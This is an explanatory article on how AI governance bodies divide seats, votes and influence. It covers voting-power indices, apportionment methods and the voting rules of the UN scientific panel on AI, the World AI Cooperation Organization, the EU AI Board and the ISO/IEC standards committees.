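# Dividing seats, votes and influence in AI governance bodies

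## What does it mean to divide influence in an AI governance body?

An AI governance body is an organisation through which several countries, companies or groups of people advise on, or decide, the rules for building and using artificial intelligence. Its founders must decide how much influence each participant has. They can give every member one vote or give some members more, and they can require about half the votes for a decision or nearly all of them. Early international organisations mostly required unanimity, and the technical unions of the nineteenth century moved to majority voting. At the end of the Second World War, the founders of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank tied votes to economic size and capital. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that draws partly on conversations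 with language models, puts the post-war mix at roughly 45% majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting.

Two branches of mathematics deal with the problem. Apportionment theory is about how to divide a fixed number of seats in proportion to size, and much of it came out of two centuries of argument over the US House of Representatives. Voting-power analysis measures how often a member's vote can change a result. The British scientist Lionel Penrose began it in 1946, and several later writers reinvented it without knowing of his work.

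### Seats, weights, thresholds and power

A seat in the body lets its holder attend, speak and usually vote, but it need not carry authority over anyone. For example, the UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 seats, but the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the panel to reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

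A member's weight is the number of votes it casts as a block. Every country in the UN General Assembly has a weight of one. In ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, the EU holds about 45% of the votes and each of the six other members about 9%. An institution can divide seats differently from votes. On the IMF's executive board, large countries have their own director while small countries jointly elect one. Each director casts the votes of all the countries they represent, so the number of seats reveals little about who can outvote whom.

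The threshold is the number or share of votes that a proposal needs to pass. It may be a simple majority, a larger majority such as two thirds, or unanimity. Some bodies use a double majority, which requires both enough members and enough population (or some other weight) in favour. The Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on EU laws, normally requires the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. A high threshold can also give one member a veto that the treaty doesn't mention. Amendments at the IMF need 85% of the votes, and according to Forethought the United States is the only country with enough votes to block them alone.

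The threshold for passing a decision matters even when all members have equal votes. In *A Priori Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2003) give the case of three members with one vote each. Of the eight possible combinations of yes and no votes, four pass under majority rule and one passes under unanimity. Moving from majority to unanimity therefore lowers the rule's decisiveness, the share of combinations that pass, from a half to an eighth. Each member's chance of being able to change the result by changing its own vote also drops, from a half to a quarter, though each still has a third of the votes.

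That chance is one way to describe power, the fourth item. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish a priori voting power, which follows from the voting rule alone, from the power a member actually has. Actual power depends on diplomatic skill, political muscle, how much members' preferences differ and how strongly each member cares about the issue. Two countries with ten votes each may differ greatly in how well they can persuade a third. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal a priori power to equality before the law, a formal equality from which nobody should expect equal results.

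The comparison seems right as a guide to design, since a body's founders can write a voting rule into a treaty but not diplomatic skill. The rule's direct effect can be limited, though. The IMF's board rarely takes formal votes and tries for consensus, so its voting rule matters mostly because it shapes what members expect would happen if somebody called a vote.

### Who claims a share

Countries are the most familiar claimants to influence. The World AI Cooperation Organization, for example, has countries as its members, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

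Companies claim seats too, because they build the systems and would have to carry out most decisions about them. The Agentic AI Foundation, for example, looks after shared open-source software for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Its parent organisation, the Linux Foundation (2025), named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the Agentic AI Foundation's eight top-tier members. A guaranteed board seat costs a top-tier member $350,000, according to the foundation's *Members* page, while approved universities, non-profits and government entities join free and have no vote.

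The remaining claimants are whole populations, either the users of an AI system or everyone it affects. They mostly take part through consultation on a model specification, a written statement of how an AI model should behave, which some developers call a constitution. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's specification as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked model answers, and the company then decided internally which of the resulting proposals to adopt.

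These claimants are hard to compare on a single scale. A government can bind its citizens by law, and a company can carry out or refuse a decision about its own models. A population can do neither, and depends on whoever picks the sample and counts the answers. The same person may also be counted several times, as a citizen, a user and a shareholder. A governance body can avoid some of this difficulty by giving each kind of claimant a fixed number of seats. Gavi, a public-private partnership that widens access to vaccines, gives developing countries five seats between them, donor countries another five, and civil society, the vaccine industry and research institutes one each. This avoids calculating how many citizens equal one manufacturer, although the founders had to make a similar judgement when they set the numbers.

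### On what basis can a member claim weight?

**Equality of members.** The strongest reason for equal votes is that a state that must obey the rules can ask for the same standing as any other in making them. Under traditional international law states are equal, and a treaty binds a small state as firmly as a large one. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026), though a seat does not necessarily mean an equal vote. Equality also has a practical attraction. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of the new organisation, suggests that many states will prefer a body that requires only sovereignty to one that requires particular political values. But equal votes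 can lead powerful states to limit a body's authority. They foresaw that the majority would outvote them in the UN General Assembly, so they made sure that its resolutions would not bind anyone.

**Population.** The argument for weighting votes by population is that votes ultimately belong to people, and equal votes for states make a citizen of a tiny country count for many times as much as a citizen of a huge one. This seems obvious now, but not everyone at the US constitutional convention of 1787 agreed. Young (2004), in *Fairness in Apportionment*, recalls that some delegates thought the taxes a state paid were the most reasonable basis. He adds that one could as easily have counted voters, or citizens of voting age, as all inhabitants. Many institutions compromise by using degressive proportionality, under which larger members get more seats or votes in total but fewer per inhabitant.

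Votes can be divided according to how much money each member contributes. Development banks still rely on the argument made by the delegates who wanted to count taxes. Contributors bear the cost of a decision and can stop paying, so votes in proportion to contributions keep them in and give them a reason to contribute more. However, these weights become outdated. Ownership shares in the World Bank closely tracked financial contributions when it began, but today some large shareholders, above all the United States, have influence out of proportion to what they currently pay.

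The strongest reason to divide influence by **computing power or capability** is feasibility. A country that controls the leading models and chips can act alone, and it will not join a body that offers it less than it could get outside. When the General Assembly appointed the UN's AI panel, a US representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, the Inquirer reported. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, lost the United States as a member after refusing it weighted votes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) follows the same logic in its "Intelsat for AGI" proposal, which would give the United States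 52% of the votes. This argument rests on bargaining strength and does not show that the strong deserve more say. In AI, it also favours those whose conduct the body may need to restrain.

**Number of users.** Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global communications satellites, weighted votes by use, at first measured by telephone traffic and later by each member's use of the satellite system itself. The case for this approach is that users live with the quality of a service every day, and that the weights change as use changes. Intelsat's later rules still capped the United States at 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. The approach is harder to apply to AI because the developer usually holds the figures on use. It can also leave out people who are affected by an AI system without using it, such as a loan applicant whom the system turns down.

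**Exposure to harm.** *Democracy and Proportionality*, by the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey, offers the fullest argument for counting people exposed to harm. They propose that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it, where a stake is the difference the decision makes to how well someone's life goes. Strong feelings about an issue do not count as a stake. Equal votes are then a special case, suitable for national elections because citizens' stakes in them are roughly equal. Where stakes differ widely, equal votes let a majority with little to lose impose a great loss on a minority, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that this violates the equal respect that equal votes were supposed to express.

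Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove that majority voting can rank options exactly as a consistent measure of the social good would. This holds if everyone votes according to their own interests and each person's weight equals the size of their stake, adjusted so that gains to the badly off count for more. But the theorem needs new weights for every pair of options, so the guarantee doesn't hold for a treaty that fixes exposure weights once for all decisions. There is also no agreement on how to weight affected people. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby defend a different criterion and argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's faces serious objections.

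Exposure to harm arguably has the best moral case of the six bases, but it is the hardest to measure. Founders can measure population with a census and contributions with bank statements, but no comparable record shows who stands to lose most from advanced AI, and every member would have a reason to overstate its own risk. In practice, founders often mix bases. For example, the IMF and the World Bank's main lending arm distribute about 5% of their votes as "basic votes", on top of those based on economic size or capital. Many weights are simply negotiated, as in the EU Council under the Treaty of Nice, where governments agreed on the numbers without an objective formula.

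### Why whole seats and block votes cause trouble

Agreement on a basis still leaves arithmetic to do. Apportionment is the division of a fixed whole number of seats among members in proportion to some measure of size. The measure need not be population: Balinski and Young, in *The Theory of Apportionment*, speak of proportion to "some numerical criterion", and the same methods would serve for dollars or chips. A member's exact share is the number of seats that strict proportion would give it, and it is almost always a fraction. (Apportionment theorists call it the quota, which is confusing, because voting-power theorists use that word for the threshold.)

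In an example from Young, three states with exact shares of 14.24, 2.41 and 4.35 divide 21 seats. Rounding each share to the nearest whole number gives them 14, 2 and 4, a total of 20, so one seat is left over.

There are two main kinds of solution. The largest-remainder method, also called Hamilton's method, gives each member the whole part of its exact share, then gives the leftover seats to the members with the largest fractions, so the extra seat goes to the state with 2.41. A divisor method divides every member's size by a common number and rounds the results by a fixed rule, such as always rounding down, with the common number chosen so that the seats add up to the total. The two methods can give different results, and a single seat can matter. Electoral votes depend partly on House seats, and Rutherford Hayes won the 1876 US presidential election by one electoral vote. Young notes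 that he would have lost if Congress had applied the apportionment method then in the statute. Rounding is likely to matter more in AI bodies than in the House, since one seat on a board of twelve is more than 8% of the total.

Block votes raise a separate problem, because a member can hold votes that never make a difference. From 1958, in the Council of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other five members' votes added up to exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

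Until the weights changed in 1973, Luxembourg held about 6% of the votes but had no a priori power. Felsenthal and Machover call a member without such power a dummy.

Measuring power therefore means counting the cases in which a vote matters. In a swing, a group of members wins with a given member and loses without it. The Banzhaf index, also called the Penrose–Banzhaf index, is a member's share of all swings when every combination of yes and no votes counts equally. The Shapley–Shubik index is based on the order in which members join a group. It is the share of all possible orderings in which a member's vote turns a losing group into a winning one. The two indices are often similar, but they are based on different ideas of power. The Banzhaf index measures influence over whether a proposal passes. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik derived theirs from the theory of bargaining games, where it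 estimates the share of a fixed prize that a member could expect to win.

Penrose argued that when each country votes as a block, its voting power should grow with the square root of its population, a principle now known as the square-root rule. A citizen's chance of tipping the national position shrinks as the population grows, but more slowly than the population grows, so a country with a hundred times as many people should have ten times the power. This reasoning assumes that citizens decide independently of one another, which is a strong assumption about any real electorate. The rule also specifies only how much power each member should have, not which voting weights and threshold would produce it.

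## How do AI bodies divide seats and votes among countries today?

Most international bodies that deal with AI either give each country one vote or fill their seats with individual experts. Weighted votes are rarer and appear mainly in Europe, in procedures whose results can bind countries that voted against them.

### The UN scientific panel

The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence serve for three years in a personal capacity, so none formally represents a government. The UN General Assembly's rules require the Secretary-General to issue an open call, draw up a list of 40 names and send it to the Assembly, which appoints them. He has to consider expertise, range of disciplines, gender and geography, but the Assembly did not reserve seats for any region. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may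 be a UN employee.

The limit on affiliation was a late addition, as a June 2025 draft capped only nationality (United Nations, 2025). The limit matters because researchers do not always work in their own country. According to the biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, six members who count towards other countries hold posts at American universities, and four of the eight African members hold posts at universities outside Africa. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most allowed.

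The cap also does little to limit the technology industry as a whole. Oweke (2026), in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main job is at a large US technology company. The members' biographies include employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, who count towards Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy rather than filling either of the two American places.

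More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, as IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) noted, and 34 other countries have one. Strict proportion to population would give China and India about seven seats each. India has one, the same as Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has roughly 50,000 inhabitants. The distribution isn't degressively proportional either, because India has more people than Germany but fewer seats.

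The balance between regions is easier to judge, because UN member states belong to five regional groups for elections. The table below compares each group's seats with the exact share it would have if all 193 member states counted equally.

| Regional group | Member states | Exact share of 40 seats | Seats held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 11.19 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 11.19 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 4.77 | 3 |
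| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 6.84 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 6.01 | 15 |

The "others" in the last group include the United States, Canada, Australia and Israel. That group has two and a half times its exact share of seats, and the other four groups all have less than theirs. Counting people instead of states would widen the gap for the Asia-Pacific group, which has more than half of the world's population and a quarter of the seats. One likely reason for the imbalance is that the Secretary-General also had to select for expertise, and AI research is concentrated in rich countries. But a requirement of "balanced geographic representation" without numbers gives whoever draws up the list a lot of discretion.

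The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States had asked for a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Only Paraguay also voted no, and because each country has one vote, its objection counted as much as the American one. The United States objected to the panel's existence and remit, so a larger American share of the seats would probably not have changed the vote.

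The Assembly also voted on all 40 names at once, which gave governments little say over individuals. Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about Russia's nominee because of his links to a state-owned bank, so it abstained on the whole list. The Secretary-General has no vote in the Assembly, so a voting-power index would give him no power, but he probably had more influence over the panel's membership than any state did.

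It is less clear how the panel reaches its own decisions. The Assembly required two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. But the founding resolution sets no threshold for approving a report. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, attributes this vagueness to governments' failure to agree on more detailed principles. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. In the UN's climate panel, by comparison, a plenary of all its member states decides on procedure.

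The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed a more political arrangement for the AI panel, in which an Advisory Council would approve the final report by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The council could also have changed the report's wording, with a two-thirds majority for each amendment. The Assembly created no such council, and the panel's findings do not need UN approval.

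The voting threshold could matter even among experts. If the panel adopted a two-thirds rule, 27 of the 40 members would have to agree, so the 15 from Western Europe and others could block a report by voting together. They could not do this under a simple majority. But experts who serve in a personal capacity have no duty to vote with their region, and they may well divide along other lines, such as discipline or how seriously they take a particular risk.

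The panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments and other interested parties. The Dialogue can't regulate anything. It produces a summary drafted by its two co-chairs, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine states, the first members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

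By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to a Chinese foreign ministry briefing reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026). The other 37 had signed but not yet ratified it.

WAICO's Council makes decisions and can admit observers and set up subsidiary bodies, while a Secretariat carries out its decisions, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European standardisation office in China. Neither SESEC nor the Chinese foreign ministry mentions how the Council votes. Two days after the signing, Hárs (2026) complained in *WAICO emerges* that the founding document was not yet public and that outsiders knew very little about the structure or budget. In August the organisation was still finalising its leadership and governance.

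The voting rule will make an unusually large difference here because the members are so unequal in size. With one vote per country, China would have 1 vote in 38, or less than 3%. If votes followed population, it would have well over a third of them, and if they followed economic output, well over half. With over half the votes, China could pass any decision that needed a simple majority, and the other 37 members' votes could not change the result.

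China's earlier institutions use different voting rules, so they do not show which one to expect. Hárs compares the organisation with two banks that China helped to create as alternatives to Western-led lenders. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank weights votes largely by capital and gives China about a quarter of them, while the New Development Bank gave its five founders equal shares. Equal votes seem likelier for a body that emphasises sovereignty and does not lend money, but this is a guess.

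If every country had an equal vote, no region could decide alone. SESEC's August list had 37 countries, with 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe, so a simple majority would have needed 19 votes. The countries that stayed out arguably matter more than this regional balance. Hárs points out that they include the United States, Japan, South Korea, India and all EU member states. Whatever its voting rule, the organisation can influence AI developers in those countries only by persuading their governments to join or cooperate.

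### The EU AI Board and the Council of Europe's convention

The EU AI Board helps the European Commission and national governments apply the EU AI Act consistently. Article 65 of the Act gives each member state one representative, so Malta has the same representation as Germany, which has about 150 times as many people. The EU's data protection supervisor attends as an observer, and the Commission's AI Office attends without a vote. The representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, or 18 of the 27.

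The Board, where Germany and Malta count equally, mostly gives advice and recommendations. Before the Commission adopts detailed binding rules for implementing the Act, it often has to consult a separate committee of the same 27 governments. That committee votes by the EU Council's double majority of states and population, so Germany has more weight there than Malta.

That procedure created the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, for example. The European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) lets the experts adopt their rules of procedure by simple majority, in agreement with the panel's secretariat. Those rules must cover voting, including a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects in time. The UN panel started work without comparable instructions.

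The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in 2024, and countries outside Europe can also join. The countries and organisations that join, called the parties, meet in a Conference of the Parties to discuss how the treaty is working and make recommendations. The parties must adopt the Conference's rules of procedure by consensus, so any one of them can hold up a voting rule it dislikes.

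The hardest question for those rules is how many votes the EU should cast. The EU signed the convention in its own name, without its member states signing individually. In June 2025, the European Commission proposed that the EU become a party (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The EU could have one vote as a single party or 27 votes on behalf of its members.

If 15 other parties joined with one vote each, the EU would have one sixteenth of the total with a single vote. With 27 votes it would have 27 of 42, enough to pass or defeat anything under a simple majority, and the other 15 parties' votes could never change the outcome.

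Negotiators of another treaty reached a compromise on EU voting, but it does not quite fit here. Knowledge Ecology International's *Voting rights in treaties* (2024) describes negotiations on a treaty about industrial designs, at which the EU asked for votes on behalf of all its members, including any that had not joined the treaty. The other negotiators refused, but agreed that the EU could vote for each member state that had joined, even if that state did not attend the meetings.

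If the compromise were applied literally to the AI convention, the EU would have no votes unless any of its members joined separately. The parties could avoid the problem by deciding everything by consensus, but then each of them would have a veto.

### Votes on AI standards

Technical standards are less visible than treaties but often affect companies more directly. They set out, for example, how a company should manage the risks of an AI system or document its training data. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards in a joint committee. Their members are national standards bodies, which need not be part of government. The American member of ISO is a private non-profit, and companies help form its position. A "national" vote on an AI standard may therefore largely reflect the views of a country's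 industry.

ISO and IEC give each national body one vote. Under their joint directives, a draft international standard passes if at least two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count.

The second test is often stricter. If 40 participating members vote and nobody else does, 27 votes in favour are enough to pass the first test, but the 13 votes against are 32.5% of the total, so the draft fails. It needs 30 votes in favour, or three quarters. National bodies that are not participating members of the committee can also vote at this stage, but their votes count only in the second test. If enough of them vote in favour, the share of votes against can fall to a quarter or less, and a draft that would otherwise fail can pass.

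CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, also have national bodies as members, but they give larger countries more weight in votes on European standards. Older editions of their regulations used the weights from the EU's Treaty of Nice, with 29 votes for Germany and 3 for Malta, and required 71% of the weighted votes cast for approval.

These votes have legal consequences. Once the Commission has published a reference to a European standard that supports the AI Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. National bodies must also adopt a European standard even if they voted against it, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. ISO and IEC do not require this of their members.

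### The rules side by side

| Body | Unit represented | Basis of weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Individual experts | No national votes; at most two members per nationality or affiliation | None in the founding resolution |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (Council) | States | Not given in the Chinese foreign ministry's or SESEC's account | Not given in either account |
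| EU AI Board | EU member states | Equal | Two thirds to adopt rules of procedure |
| Council of Europe convention (Conference of the Parties) | States and the EU | Left to the rules of procedure | Consensus to adopt those rules |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | Equal | Two thirds of participating members in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies | Larger countries count for more | A large majority of weighted votes |

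Countries accept equal votes where they can ignore the result, as with advice from the AI Board or an ISO standard. Bodies tend to weight votes when a decision binds the members that opposed it, as with European standards and the AI Act's implementing rules. The IMF, which weights votes and controls substantial funds, fits the same pattern. The evidence from AI bodies alone is limited, though, because both weighted cases are European and may reflect the EU Council's voting practices. The World AI Cooperation Organization will be a useful test outside Europe if its Council gains the power to bind its members.

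## How can seats be shared out in proportion to size?

Suppose the founders of an AI council divide its ten seats among three members in proportion to the number of AI users in each member's territory. Member A has 430 million users, B has 426 million and C has 144 million. The total is one billion, so each seat represents 100 million users and the exact shares are 4.30, 4.26 and 1.44. Rounding each share to the nearest whole number gives A and B four seats each and C one, which leaves one seat unassigned.

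There are six well-known methods for sharing out seats in proportion to size, all from disputes over the US House of Representatives. Europeans later reinvented some of them to share seats among political parties, so two of the methods have two names each.

### The largest-remainder method

Alexander Hamilton's largest-remainder method first gives A, B and C the whole parts of their exact shares, which are 4, 4 and 1 seats. The leftover seat goes to C because its fraction, 0.44, is larger than the other two, 0.30 and 0.26. The final allocation is 4, 4 and 2.

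The method is easy to explain, and it gives every member its exact share rounded either down or up. None of the other five methods guarantees this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House of Representatives Apportionment Formula* (2013). In a 1992 paper for the Census Bureau, Lawrence Ernst writes that the method also minimises the total distance between seats and exact shares. In the example, that distance is 1.12 seats, but it would have been 1.40 if A had received the tenth seat instead. But Congress abandoned the method because a state could lose a seat when the House grew.

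### The five divisor methods

In a divisor method, each member's size is divided by a common divisor, a number of users per seat, to get its quotient. The founders raise the divisor if the rounded quotients add up to too many seats and lower it if the total is too small.

The methods differ only in their rounding point. This is the value between a whole number, a, and the next, a + 1, above which a quotient is rounded up. The table gives each method's rule and applies it to the ten-seat council.

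| Method | Rounding point between a and a + 1 | Divisors that fill ten seats (millions) | Quotients for A, B, C at one such divisor | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson (D'Hondt) | a + 1 | 85.2 to 86 | 5.03, 4.98, 1.68 (at 85.5) | 5, 4, 1 |
| Webster (Sainte-Laguë) | a + ½ | 95.6 to 96 | 4.49, 4.45, 1.503 (at 95.8) | 4, 4, 2 |
| Huntington–Hill | √(a(a + 1)) | 96.2 to 101.8 | 4.30, 4.26, 1.44 (at 100) | 4, 4, 2 |
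| Dean | 2a(a + 1)/(2a + 1) | 96.8 to 108 | 4.30, 4.26, 1.44 (at 100) | 4, 4, 2 |
| Adams | a | 107.5 to 142 | 3.58, 3.55, 1.20 (at 120) | 4, 4, 2 |

Jefferson's method rounds every fraction down. A divisor of 100 million fills only nine seats, so the divisor has to fall until a quotient reaches the next whole number. A's quotient does so just before B's, so A gets an extra seat because of four million users. Adams's method rounds every fraction up, while Webster's rounds to the nearest whole number.

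The Huntington–Hill rule uses the geometric mean of the two whole numbers, and the Dean rule uses the harmonic mean. Both means lie below the midpoint, and the gap is widest for small numbers. Under Huntington–Hill, a member needs a quotient of 1.414 for its second seat, 4.472 for its fifth and 20.494 for its twenty-first. C therefore gets a second seat with a quotient of 1.44, but A does not get a fifth with 4.30.

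Webster's method only narrowly gives 4, 4, 2. If C had 143 million users, the result would be 5, 4, 1. Few counts of AI users are likely to be accurate to within 1%, so on a real council, counting errors could easily decide who gets the tenth seat.

A divisor method can also hand out seats one at a time. *Sequential Apportionments from Stationary Divisor Methods* (Jones, Ohlinger and Wilson, 2025) describes the procedure for D'Hondt. Each member's size is divided by one more than the number of seats it already has, and the member with the highest result gets the next seat. In the example, A and B take the first four seats alternately and C takes the fifth. A takes the tenth because its figure is 86 million (430 million divided by 5), against 85.2 million for B and 72 million for C.

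The order is useful when the posts differ. In Northern Ireland, parties choose ministries in this order. After the 2022 election, the two largest parties, Sinn Féin and the Democratic Unionist Party, took the first four of seven ministries in turn, and the much smaller Ulster Unionist Party took the fifth. An AI council could share out committee chairs in the same way. But the formula doesn't ensure that everyone takes part, and the Democratic Unionists held up the formation of that government until 2024.

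### What each method equalises

Each divisor method has its own measure of inequality between two members, and it shares out seats so that moving a seat from one member to another never reduces the inequality between them on that measure. According to Young, the mathematician Edward Huntington showed in 1921 that such tests produce only five methods, the five in the table above.

The two possible results for the ten-seat council differ only in whether A or C gets the last seat, so the measures can be compared on that pair.

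| Method | Measure of inequality | Between A and C at 5, 4, 1 | Between A and C at 4, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson | Seats the worse-off member lacks, at the other's rate | 0.67 | 1.97 |
| Webster | Difference in seats per 100 million users | 0.468 | 0.459 |
| Huntington–Hill | Percentage difference in users per seat | 67% | 49% |
| Dean | Difference in users per seat | 58 million | 35.5 million |
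| Adams | Extra seats the better-off member has, at the other's rate | 2.01 | 0.66 |

By Jefferson's measure, if A, B and C have 5, 4 and 1 seats, C lacks 0.67 of a seat, because it would have 1.67 at A's rate. If they have 4, 4 and 2, A lacks 1.97 seats at C's rate. The first shortfall is smaller, so Jefferson's method gives C one seat.

Some of the methods also optimise a measure of representation across the whole council. *Generalizations of Divisor Methods to Approval and Score Voting* (2017) describes Webster's method as making representation per voter as even as possible by minimising its variance. Jefferson's method instead keeps the highest representation per voter as low as possible. It therefore favours 5, 4, 1, where the best-represented users are A's with 1.16 seats per 100 million, over 4, 4, 2, where they are C's with 1.39.

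Choosing a method by picking the best measure of inequality is easy for litigants to exploit, because they can argue for the measure that gives them more seats. In 1991 Montana sued the US government, arguing that the difference in people per seat was the only proper test. That test leads to Dean's method, which would have given Montana a second seat. Massachusetts argued in its own case for the difference in seats per person, which leads to Webster's method and would have given Massachusetts an eleventh seat. The Supreme Court upheld Huntington–Hill in 1992. Ernst, who wrote much of the government's technical evidence, thinks there is no single best method, because the answer depends on the criterion.

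For a council meant to represent users, equalising seats per user seems more natural than equalising users per seat. As Massachusetts argued, equalising the size of districts treats representatives equally, when the aim is to treat citizens equally. This still leaves open whether to measure the gap in absolute terms, which leads to Webster's method, or in percentage terms, which leads to Huntington–Hill.

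### Do the methods favour large or small members?

Bias is a stronger reason to choose one method over another. If fractions are dropped, a member with a quotient of 40.5 loses about 1% of its entitlement, but a member with a quotient of 1.5 loses a third. The US used Jefferson's method, which drops fractions, for all five apportionments from 1791 to 1830. Over those five, New York's exact shares added up to 123.6 seats and it received 128, while Delaware's added up to 8.5 and it received six.

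Balinski and Young measured this systematically by recalculating 19 US censuses, up to 1970, under all five divisor methods. They left out states with exact shares below half a seat, since the constitution guarantees those a seat anyway. They then compared seats per head in the smallest third of states with seats per head in the largest third. They also counted how often the smaller state in a pair came out better represented, where 50% would be neutral. Ernst reports their results:

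| Method | Average advantage of small states | Pairs in which the smaller state did better |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 18.3% | 77.2% |
| Dean | 5.2% | 56.6% |
| Huntington–Hill | 3.4% | 54.6% |
| Webster | 0.3% | 51.5% |
| Jefferson | −15.7% | 25.0% |

Young later extended the comparison to 22 censuses. Huntington–Hill would have given small states about 3.6% more seats than their exact shares, and Webster less than 0.1% more.

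The United States has used Huntington–Hill since 1941, partly because committees of eminent mathematicians had called it neutral. They reasoned that, of the five methods, two favoured small states more and two favoured large states more. That only compares the methods with each other, so it doesn't show that Huntington–Hill is neutral. Party interest also helped, as the change moved one seat from Republican-leaning Michigan to Democratic Arkansas. The choice of method has a small effect, but it can still decide who gets a seat. New York lost one after the 2020 census because it was 89 people short, and *Malapportionment of the US House of Representatives* calculates that it would have kept the seat under Webster's method.

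Ernst, on the government's side in the Massachusetts case, made the strongest challenge to Balinski and Young's figures. He left out every state with an exact share below one seat, not just those below half a seat. The small-state advantage under Huntington–Hill then fell to 1.8%, and Webster gave large states a 0.9% advantage. The judges agreed that almost no evidence of bias remained.

However, Balinski and Young's cut-off seems to give the better test of the rounding rule. Webster's method gives one seat to every state with a quotient between 0.5 and 1.5, so states below 1 gain and states above 1 lose. Ernst's version leaves out most of the states that gain but keeps those that lose.

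Evidence from outside the US censuses also favours Webster's method, along with the largest-remainder method. *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege* (2019) found that the smallest party did better than the largest in 48.5% of simulated elections under both methods. In *Asymptotic bias of some election methods*, Janson (2011) proved that when there are many seats, neither method is biased on average for or against members of any size.

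Janson also gives a formula for the bias of the other simple methods. In a body of m members, a member with a fraction p of the population receives on average (β − ½)(mp − 1) seats more than its exact share, where β is 1 for Jefferson, ½ for Webster and 0 for Adams.

The formula holds because rounding down, compared with neutral rounding, takes half a seat from each member on average. Lowering the divisor returns those m/2 seats in proportion to size, so a member gets back mp/2, for a net change of mp/2 − ½. Members of above-average size therefore gain seats on average. In the three-member example, C loses an average of 0.28 of a seat under Jefferson's method, and A and B gain about 0.14 each. The gains can be larger when there are more members. In a body of 20, one member with half of all users would gain about 4.5 seats on average.

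These results concern individual members. Hyman and Tideman (2022), in *A New Perspective on Impartial and Unbiased Apportionment*, suggest looking at groups of similar-sized members instead. They call a method impartial if two groups with the same total population receive the same number of seats, even if one group has many small states and the other has a few large ones. A body with dozens of small members might reasonably care more about impartiality between groups than about any individual state's average.

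### Guaranteed seats and caps

Adams, Dean and Huntington–Hill automatically give every member at least one seat, because they round any number between 0 and 1 up to 1. This works only if there are at least as many seats as members. The other three methods need a separate guarantee, and its wording matters a lot.

A rule of "at least one seat each" changes nothing in the example, because C already has a seat under every method. A rule of "one seat each, and the rest by Jefferson's method" leaves seven seats to divide. These go 3, 3, 1, for totals of 4, 4, 2. Jones and colleagues prove that this procedure always gives the same result as Adams's method. A small change in a treaty's wording could therefore replace the method most generous to large members with the one most generous to small members.

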